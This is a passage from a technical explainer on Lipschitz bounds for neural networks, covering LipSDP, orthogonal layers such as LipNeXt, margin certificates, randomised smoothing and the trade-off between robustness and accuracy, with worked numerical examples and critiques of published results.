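Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain tighter bounds by considering several layers together. Their method, LipSDP, requires only that the slope of each activation function stay within fixed limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU. If the input to a ReLU unit changes by d and its output by e, then e lies between 0 and d, so e(d − e) is never negative.

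For a network with one hidden layer, let Δx be the change in the input and Δy the change in the output. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which some non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one for each hidden unit, satisfy

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ)

for all values of Δx and eᵢ. In the real network the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. Both sides are quadratic, which turns the condition into a requirement that a certain matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Minimising L² under such a requirement is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard software finds the global minimum.

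The pair of layers diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) is small enough to check by hand, ignoring the final ReLU, which cannot raise the constant. Choose L = 2, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 8. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

(2x₁ − e₁)² + 4(x₂ − e₂)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the entries of Δx. This is never negative, so the constant is at most 2, which is exact. A cheaper version of LipSDP uses one multiplier for the whole layer. The best choice is λ = 5, which proves a bound of 2.5. The last column of the table multiplies the bounds for ten separate pairs.

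| Method | One pair | Ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 2 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 2 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 2.5 | 9,537 |
| Product of spectral norms | 4 | 1,048,576 |

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third version that couples pairs of neurons, which they described as the most accurate. Pauli and colleagues showed that it is not a valid bound, because it assumes that the difference between two neurons' signals obeys the same slope limits as a single signal. Suppose the input to one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input to another rises from 0 to 1. The difference between their inputs rises by 0.5, but the difference between their outputs falls by 1, which is impossible for a function whose slope lies between 0 and 1. For a small network that approximates a cosine and has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, the coupled version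 allows bounds arbitrarily close to zero. The versions with one multiplier per neuron or per layer are unaffected. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* still cites the disproved lemma in its account of the method.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that for networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, their bounds were very close to the true constants. They judged this by using the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower limit. For ReLU networks, this norm is guaranteed to be a lower limit only if some input makes every unit active at once. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes x and has a slope of 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. The bounds are still valid, but the evidence that they are nearly exact is weaker than it seems.

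LipSDP is limited mainly by network size. With one multiplier per neuron, it took about 12 minutes on a nine-core computer to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units. A network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers took the same time, but only because Fazlyab and colleagues split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied their bounds, which brings back the looseness of the product wherever two pieces meet. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) divides the work without losing accuracy. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most of the large matrix in LipSDP is zero, and the paper replaces the condition on that matrix with an equivalent set of conditions on smaller ones. This helps most with deep networks.

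Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as still much less scalable than the product of norms. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) say that the time taken by the semidefinite step in training grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons makes it take about eight times as long. They avoid this by giving each layer its own condition, but they prove that the best value for each layer is then the square of its spectral norm. Multiplying these values gives the square of the ordinary product bound, so fully separating the layers removes the gain in accuracy. To save more time, they check each condition only on a random subspace. Such a check can miss the direction that the layer stretches most, so passing it does not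 by itself prove a bound.

### Local bounds

A bound for a small region around one input can be much tighter, because many ReLU units cannot switch on or off within that region. In the ten pairs of layers, every unit is active at the input (1, 1) and stays active if the input moves by less than 1. The network is therefore linear in that region, and multiplying its matrices gives the exact local constant, 1,024. Around (−1, −1), every unit is inactive, so the local constant is zero.

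To find which units can switch, an algorithm computes a range for every signal in the first layer, then uses these ranges to compute those in the next layer, and so on. Abdeen and colleagues also use such ranges to tighten the slope limits for smooth activation functions. For example, the slope of the hyperbolic tangent lies between 0 and 1 overall, but between 0.42 and 1 for inputs from −1 to 1. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network they may rule out few switches unless the region is very small. A local bound also applies only to its own region, so the algorithm has to compute a new bound for every new input.

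### Limiting the norm of each layer

Another option is to train a network for which the simple product is already small, rather than find a tight bound for a finished one. In 2018, Takeru Miyato, Toshiki Kataoka and colleagues introduced spectral normalisation for image generators that train against a second network, whose task is to tell generated images from real ones. Their method divides each weight matrix of the second network by an estimate of its spectral norm. If the estimates were exact, every layer would have a norm of 1 and the network's Lipschitz constant could not exceed 1.

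Gouk and colleagues instead correct the weights after each training step, replacing W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ).

This step leaves a weight matrix unchanged if its norm is at most λ and otherwise scales it down to norm λ. A network with d layers then has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ. With λ = 2 and ten layers, this bound is 1,024.

Gouk and colleagues point out that spectral normalisation, as first published, handles a convolutional layer by arranging its filter weights in a small matrix and taking the norm of that matrix, which can differ greatly from the norm of the layer. For example, a single-channel 3-by-3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a norm of 1 when the weights are arranged as a row, but it multiplies every pixel of a uniformly grey image by 3, except at the edges. Ten such layers could magnify a change by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, although the matrix norm of each is 1.

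Both methods scale the whole matrix, including directions it did not stretch too much. Dividing diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) by their norms gives diag(1, ½) and diag(½, 1), so each pair now halves every coordinate. The bound for ten pairs is 1, but the true constant is 1/1,024. The network is therefore far flatter than the limit allows, which makes separating the classes harder.

### Orthogonal layers

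An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation or reflection, preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a stack of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, the same as the product of the norms. Misalignment between layers does not matter because each layer preserves length in every direction. This is why 1-Lipschitz networks, which are built to keep their Lipschitz constant at or below 1, mostly use orthogonal layers.

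Ordinary training steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. One solution is to train an unrestricted square matrix V and compute the orthogonal matrix from it. Let A now stand for V − Vᵀ, so that exchanging its rows and columns reverses its sign. Two formulas then give an orthogonal matrix:

- the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A);
- the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

If A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the Cayley transform is a rotation by 90 degrees and the exponential is a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. The Cayley transform needs a matrix inverse, and the exponential needs enough terms of its series to be accurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, identify this extra computation as a major obstacle to building larger 1-Lipschitz networks. For convolutions, the Cayley method also needs a Fourier transform of the weights.

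Almost-orthogonal layers, which Prach and Lampert proposed in 2022, avoid both the inverse and the series. They divide column i of V by

√(Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ),

which guarantees a spectral norm of at most 1. (Hu and colleagues print the formula without the square root, which would turn the one-by-one matrix 0.1 into 10.) For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), both columns are divided by √45, and the singular values become 1 and 1/3. The result meets the limit but is not orthogonal. According to Hu and colleagues, experiments show that training brings such layers close to orthogonality by the end.

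### Why ReLU wastes slope

Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to fit a sine wave with a small, fast ripple on top. With λ = 1, the networks did not capture the general trend of the sine, although a sine wave has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With larger values of λ, they fit the sine and then the ripple. Gouk and colleagues presumed that the training process caused the failure at λ = 1, but the ReLUs are at least partly responsible.

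A ReLU network whose weight matrices all have a spectral norm of at most 1 cannot represent |x|, which has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. To reach a slope of size 1, the network must not shorten a change in the signal at any layer. ReLU shortens the change whenever a changing signal reaches an inactive unit. Every first-layer unit that receives a changing signal must therefore be active on both sides of zero, which makes the layer's output linear in x. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn, so the network's output is a straight line.

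If a network has one hidden layer and its weight vectors w and v have length at most 1, the steepest V shape it can produce has a slope of ½. Here wᵢ is the weight into hidden unit i and vᵢ is the weight out of it. The network's slope can change by at most Σ|vᵢwᵢ| from left to right, and this sum is at most 1. The slope of a V changes from −s to s, so 2s is at most 1 and s is at most ½. Two hidden units with inputs x/√2 and −x/√2 and output weights of 1/√2 reach this limit by producing |x|/2. More layers raise the limit towards 1 without reaching it, and two hidden layers allow a slope of at least 0.56.

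An activation function that never shortens a change removes the problem. The simplest example is the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. In 2019, Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proposed sorting the signals within small groups instead. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of any change that leaves the order the same. In groups of two, the function is called MinMax and turns the pair (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). A network can then compute |x| at full slope by sending x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which MinMax turns into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and applying the output weights 1/√2 and −1/√2.

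Hu and colleagues show that MinMax is equivalent to rotating each pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. Their own activation function skips the rotations and takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the signals, three quarters by default, leaving the rest unchanged. With orthogonal layers and any of these activations, the Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists, so every local Lipschitz constant equals 1.

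### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, from January 2026, keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by updating them directly instead of computing them from unrestricted ones. It also has no convolutions, which Hu and colleagues justify with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that treat opposite edges of the image as adjacent. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses the sign of its values.

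The proof assumes an equality without proving it, and the theorem fails for a filter as wide as the image. For example, on an image three pixels wide, a horizontal filter with the weights 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3 preserves the length of every input. The theorem holds for filters less than half as wide and high as the image, which is the usual case. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and moves a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of four directions, so that information can travel across the image.

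An ordinary training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from the weight matrix X. This generally destroys orthogonality, just as a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. LipNeXt first removes the part of the step that would stretch X, keeping

S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.

It then replaces X with X exp(−ηS), where η is a small positive step size. Because S is antisymmetric (its transpose is −S), the exponential is a rotation and X stays orthogonal. In practice, LipNeXt trains with Adam, a common algorithm that uses running averages of the gradients. Hu and colleagues' general formula makes the averaged update antisymmetric as a final step, but their detailed algorithm omits this step. Without it, the exponential would not generally be a rotation.

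Updating the weights this way takes little computation because each step is small. A method that computes the whole matrix as an exponential may need many terms of the series, whereas LipNeXt only needs the exponential of one step. If the step's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops the series at the squared term. It continues to the cubic term for norms up to 0.25 and to the fourth-power term for norms up to 1, and uses the full exponential only for larger steps. Hu and colleagues say this adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

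Cutting off the series introduces small errors. With a step of 0.05, the approximate rotation can stretch a vector by up to 2 parts in 10 million, so 10,000 such steps could stretch it by up to 0.2%. At the end of each pass through the training data, LipNeXt therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It does this by computing the singular values of X and setting them all to 1. This takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per pass.

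LipNeXt also uses Lookahead, which stabilises training by periodically averaging the current weights with earlier ones. A direct average would not be orthogonal. For example, averaging no rotation with a rotation by 90 degrees shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the steps taken since the earlier weights and applies half the total to those weights as a single rotation, which is 45 degrees in this example. Leaving out either Lookahead or the periodic correction lowered certified robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on two sets of small photographs. With both in place, Hu and colleagues trained networks with one and two billion weights on ImageNet.

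## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee against adversarial examples, and what does it cost?

A Lipschitz bound, combined with the margin on a particular input, proves that no perturbation below a certain size (the certified radius) can change the predicted class. This proof takes almost no computation, but networks with large certified radii usually misclassify more unaltered images.

### The margin certificate

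Let L be a Lipschitz bound for the whole vector of scores, with Euclidean length as the norm. A perturbation δ then moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to close the gap between the correct class and some rival. If the correct score falls by a and the rival's rises by b, the gap shrinks by a + b, while a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖². For a given a² + b², the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. The class therefore cannot change as long as

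‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama prove this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) and call the ball of safe perturbations the guarded area. In the earlier example with scores of 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox", the margin is 1.5. If L = 1, the certified radius is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie moves both "cat" and "dog" to 3.25, which shifts the score vector by √(0.75² + 0.75²) ≈ 1.06. If L = 10, the radius is only 0.106.

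The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula in which the radius is margin/L when the norm is the sum of absolute entries and margin/(2L) when the norm is the largest absolute entry. In each case, L must be a bound for the same norm.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last layer is linear, which replaces √2 L with L₀‖w − w′‖. Here L₀ bounds the network up to the last layer, and w and w′ are the last layer's weight vectors for the correct class and the rival class. If a two-class network has the weight vectors (3, 4) and (3, 3), the distance between them is 1 and √2 times the last layer's spectral norm is about 9.3, so the sharper version certifies a radius about nine times as large.

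Even so, the certified radius can be far smaller than the perturbation an attacker needs. In an ordinarily trained network for images of 28 by 28 pixels, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while their attack found perturbations with a median length of 0.97. Most of this gap came from the Lipschitz bound, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. Using the steepest slope near each image would still have given radii too small by a factor of 1.8, because the network's output rarely changes that steeply along an attacker's whole path.

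Their training method narrows the gap. It adds √2 cL to the score of every wrong class, where c is the desired radius, so a prediction counts as correct only if the right class outscores every other class by more than that amount. Training can achieve this by widening the margins or lowering L. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the typical perturbation that fooled the ordinary network. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

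A network with a small certified radius may still be hard to attack. For a 16-layer network trained this way on photographs of house numbers, the median certified radius was only 0.029, but 55% of the images withstood an attack of length 0.5, compared with 21% for a network trained with weight decay. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The 55% was measured with only one type of attack, so a stronger one might reduce it.

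### Why L alone means nothing

Robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant L, so a network with L = 1 is not necessarily more robust than one with L = 100. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary, and therefore the same accuracy and adversarial examples. In the cat example with L = 10, the division reduces the margin from 1.5 to 0.15 and L to 1, so the certified radius is still 0.106.

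A limit of 1 on the Lipschitz constant therefore does not restrict which boundaries a classifier can draw. For two classes, the classifier can use the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other and has a slope of 1 however intricate the boundary is. A classifier with a single score f has a certified radius of |f(x)|/L, which for the signed distance equals the distance to the nearest input of the other class. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The argument does not extend to regression, where the scale of the output matters and a 1-Lipschitz network cannot represent functions such as 2x.

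### How the loss sets the balance

If the Lipschitz limit excludes no decision boundaries, the low accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks needs another explanation. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of it to the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the absolute size of the scores. They multiply the scores by a temperature τ before computing the loss, whereas most other work, including defensive distillation, divides by the temperature. Training a 1-Lipschitz network with τ = 10 is equivalent to training a 10-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss.

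Suppose nine training examples of class A lie at 0 on a line and one example of class B lies at 1. A positive score means class A. A 1-Lipschitz classifier's scores at these two points can differ by at most 1. Minimising the total cross-entropy gives the following scores.

| τ | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 9 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 10 of 10 |
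| 100 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 10 of 10 |

With τ = 1, the best classifier misclassifies the B example, which allows a certified radius of 2.34 for the nine A examples. With τ = 10, it classifies every example correctly, but no certified radius exceeds 0.61. Certified robust accuracy at radius 1 is therefore 90% for τ = 1 and zero for τ = 10, although the τ = 10 classifier is more accurate on clean inputs. The best classifier gets the B example right once τ exceeds ln 17, or about 2.83.

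As τ approaches zero, the loss depends only on the average signed score, which counts wrong answers as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the best average can have an error rate close to 50%, even if the classes do not overlap. A very large τ makes a 1-Lipschitz network behave like an unconstrained one, where larger scores can always reduce the cross-entropy further, so training keeps raising the Lipschitz constant. In one of their tests of an unconstrained network on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

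Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, varied the Lipschitz limit directly and kept the ordinary loss. Their CIFAR-10 results include the following.

| Limit L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
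| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

Raising L from 1 to 4 improves all three figures, so the tightest limit is not the most robust. Beyond L = 4, clean accuracy continues to rise while certified accuracy and accuracy under attack fall, with certified accuracy falling much faster. At L = 128, the network still classifies a third of the images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, but the certificate covers less than 1% of the images at a radius of 0.14. Ordinary adversarial training achieved 87.0% on clean images and 61.9% under the same attack, which is better than any network in the table, but it provides no certificate.

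LiST chooses L automatically by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm uses held-out images to find a number T such that dividing the scores by T improves calibration. It then replaces L with L/T. An overconfident network has T above 1, so it gets a tighter limit. Dividing a finished network's scores by T would also calibrate it, but the margin and L would shrink by the same factor, leaving the certified radius unchanged.

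On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to final limits of about 35, within 3% of one another. The resulting network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255, although another table in the same paper gives about 26% for what appears to be the same setting. Calibration is a reproducible way to choose L, but the calibrated value is not necessarily the best for robustness. With L = 4, certified accuracy was 62.1%. To favour robustness, Chiron and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, much as Tsuzuku and colleagues add a fixed amount to the wrong classes' scores. Subtracting 3 raised certified accuracy to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%, and the probabilities remained well calibrated.

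### How large the certified radii are

Researchers usually scale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, so a change of one grey level becomes 1/255. The table converts common radii to grey levels. A colour image has three values per pixel.

| Radius | Change to a single value | Equal change to every value, 32 by 32 pixels | Equal change to every value, 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
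| 36/255 | 36 levels | 0.65 levels | 0.09 levels |
| 108/255 | 108 levels | 1.95 levels | 0.28 levels |
| 1 | 255 levels | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |

Image files normally store whole grey levels, so within a radius of 36/255 an attacker can change at most 1,296 of the larger image's 150,528 values by one level each. The attacks on ImageNet networks in the earlier comparison of gradient penalties and adversarial training could change every value by 4 levels, a Euclidean distance of about 6.1.

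### Certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks on ImageNet for radii of 36/255 and 1, and compared them with LiResNet and BRONet, two earlier families of Lipschitz-bounded networks.

| Network | Weights | Radius 36/255: clean, certified | Radius 1: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | not reported |
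| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The 2-billion-weight LipNeXt has the best result in every column. At the smaller radius, however, its certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet with about 1/23 as many weights. That BRONet was trained with extra images from an image generator, while LipNeXt did not use synthetic images on ImageNet, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. At radius 1, LipNeXt is 8 points above a LiResNet with about 1/40 as many weights.

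All of these networks are much less accurate on clean images than unconstrained ones. The ordinarily trained Swin Transformer in the earlier comparison reached 84.2% on ImageNet. Certifying the larger radius also lowers LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network was not always more robust.

| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
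| 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million weights, synthetic images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million weights, synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images worsens as the network fits a small training set more closely. Training with synthetic images raised every figure. An older network with almost-orthogonal layers reached 49.0% certified accuracy at 108/255 without extra data, more than either LipNeXt model, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

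### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network's weights. The user adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes the most frequent answer. Unlike the noise in Bishop's analysis, this noise is added when the finished classifier makes predictions. The method works for any network, because averaging over noise smooths even an abrupt change in its output.

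Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the probability that the network gives the most frequent answer on a noisy copy, and q the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.98 about 2. After this conversion, each class's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. A perturbation δ can therefore lower the leading score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the gap closes by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, which gives the formula. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each score separately, so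 both scores can change at the maximum rate.

The worst case is a flat boundary. If a network divides its inputs by a flat surface at a distance d from x, the noisy input stays on x's side with probability Φ(d/σ). The converted score is then d/σ, which falls by exactly 1/σ for each unit of movement towards the surface. Cohen and colleagues show that no other network with the same p can have its majority class change at a smaller distance, so the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and 1.16 when p = 0.99 and q = 0.01.

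Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples, and the certificate holds only with high probability. If the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.8σ.

Cohen and colleagues report the following approximate results for ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

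| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

These 2019 smoothing figures are higher than LipNeXt's at both of its radii, 36/255 and 1. At radius 1, smoothing certifies 37% of images and LipNeXt 22.4%. A certificate at radius 0.5 also holds at 36/255, so smoothing certifies at least 49% of images there (the table's top row), compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%.

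More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically shifts each colour value by more than 100 grey levels. On a 224 by 224 image, the noise has a total length of about 194, compared with a certified radius of around 1. Ordinary networks recognise such images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

Later methods use a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier can be treated as one network. These methods can therefore use an existing classifier, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which has 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misestimates the noise and returns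 images that differ from those the classifier was trained on. They therefore train the classifier on the noise that causes the most damaging of these errors, and report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The main disadvantage of smoothing is that it takes far more computation than a 1-Lipschitz network, which certifies an image with one pass and a division. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* certifies 250, so a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

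Hu and colleagues also argue that a failure rate of up to 0.1% rules out smoothing where security is critical. This objection, too, is mostly about computation, because more samples can reduce the rate. If all the copies agree, doubling their number lowers the permitted failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million without reducing the certified radius.

The difference in speed is especially large when a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian. Massena and colleagues found their Lipschitz certificates for street scenes about 600 times faster to compute than smoothing certificates of comparable strength. Their method also accounts for the limit on the attack's total size across all pixels. Suppose each of three pixels has a certified radius of 0.4 and the attack has a length of 0.5. No single pixel is guaranteed to keep its label, but changing two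 labels would take a length of at least √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57, so the attack can change at most one.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that making a classifier robust to adversarial examples must sometimes reduce its accuracy. They used an artificial problem with two classes, 1 and −1. One feature of each input equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many other features are each only weakly related to the class. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Their average is 0.03 times the class plus noise with standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

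An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The sign of their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the attack, but it is only 95% accurate. For any classifier in this problem, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the error rate on clean inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack.

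Yao-Yuan Yang, Cyrus Rashtchian and colleagues replied in 2020 that robustness and accuracy need not conflict when the classes are well separated. Suppose any two inputs from different classes, A and B, are at least 2r apart. Let an input's score be half of its distance to the nearest member of B minus half of its distance to the nearest member of A. Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so the score is 1-Lipschitz. A member of A is at distance zero from A and at least 2r from B, so its score is at least r. By the same argument, a member of B scores at most −r. The sign of the score therefore classifies every member of both classes correctly, with a certified radius of at least r.

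The two results are compatible because the classes in the artificial problem overlap. For separated classes, accuracy and robustness conflict only when the certified radius exceeds half the distance between the classes. In the example with A at 0 and B at 1, a classifier can label every example correctly with a certified radius of 0.5, but no classifier can certify both points at a larger radius. Béthune and colleagues similarly argue that robustness can rise to a certain level without any loss of accuracy, and that going further requires accepting more errors.

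Béthune and colleagues cite the 2020 study as evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separated. The theorem requires more than separation in a finite data set, since additional images from different classes could lie closer together. It also proves only that a suitable function exists. Computing that function would require knowing every possible member of both classes, but a network has to learn from a limited sample.

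Overlap between classes is still an unlikely explanation for LipNeXt's low clean accuracy on ImageNet. At a radius of 36/255, the conflict would arise only if images of different classes were less than 72/255 apart, and photographs of different objects almost always differ by far more. The loss of accuracy probably comes mainly from the difficulty of learning a suitable function with the available data and architectures. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since LipNeXt with synthetic images reached 92.7% clean accuracy, about the same as the 93.0% of an ordinary network in Chiron and colleagues' tests. The two networks differed in size and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. For smoothed classifiers, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several studies as pointing to an inherent trade-off.

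### Changes outside the certificate

Many harmless changes are too large for these certificates. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one grey level changes it by a Euclidean distance of 1.52, which is outside a radius of 1. If the image contains a vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge sideways by one pixel switches 672 values between the two extremes, a distance of about 26. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves many edges at once. No useful Euclidean radius would include such rotations, so certifying them takes a separate analysis in which the angle varies.

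For a new image without a label, a certificate proves only that the network's answer is stable. The answer can still be wrong, for example when the image shows an object that was not in the training data.

Some small changes to an input should change the output. In a greyscale scan of a price, the decimal point in "1.5" might be a single black pixel. Erasing that pixel changes the scan by a distance of 1 and turns the price into "15". A network with a certified radius above 1 around the original scan would have to give both scans the same reading.

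## Does smoothness explain why networks generalise?

Large networks can fit random labels, so a good fit to the training data does not explain why they also perform well on new data. Smoothness is one candidate explanation. If a network's output changes slowly as its input changes, its output for a new input should resemble its output for a similar training example. Theorists have used this idea to derive upper bounds on the generalisation gap, but for realistic networks nearly all of these bounds are so loose that they guarantee nothing. The experimental evidence is stronger, though most of it is correlational.

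### Counting smooth functions

Suppose training picks one function from a list of N functions that we wrote down before seeing any data. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, explains how the length of the list limits the gap. The average loss of any single function on n random examples is probably close to its average over the whole population. For all N functions to be close at once, we have to allow for the unluckiest of them. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most

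√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ.

A finite list of functions can come close to every member of some infinite classes of Lipschitz functions. One such class contains the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that have values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. We can divide the interval into 100 equal cells and replace the function in each cell by its value at the centre, rounded to the nearest tenth. The resulting staircase is never more than 0.1 away from the function. Between neighbouring cells, it stays level or changes by 0.1 in either direction. With 11 possible starting heights and 99 boundaries, there are at most 11 × 3⁹⁹ staircases. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions needed to come this close to every member.

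The logarithm of 11 × 3⁹⁹ is only 111, so the list is short enough to be useful. With more inputs, the number of cells multiplies. The table uses δ = 0.01 and measures distance by the largest entry. It omits the rounding error, which adds at most 0.2 to each bound.

| Number of inputs | Cells | Bound on the gap with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.08 | 5,800 |
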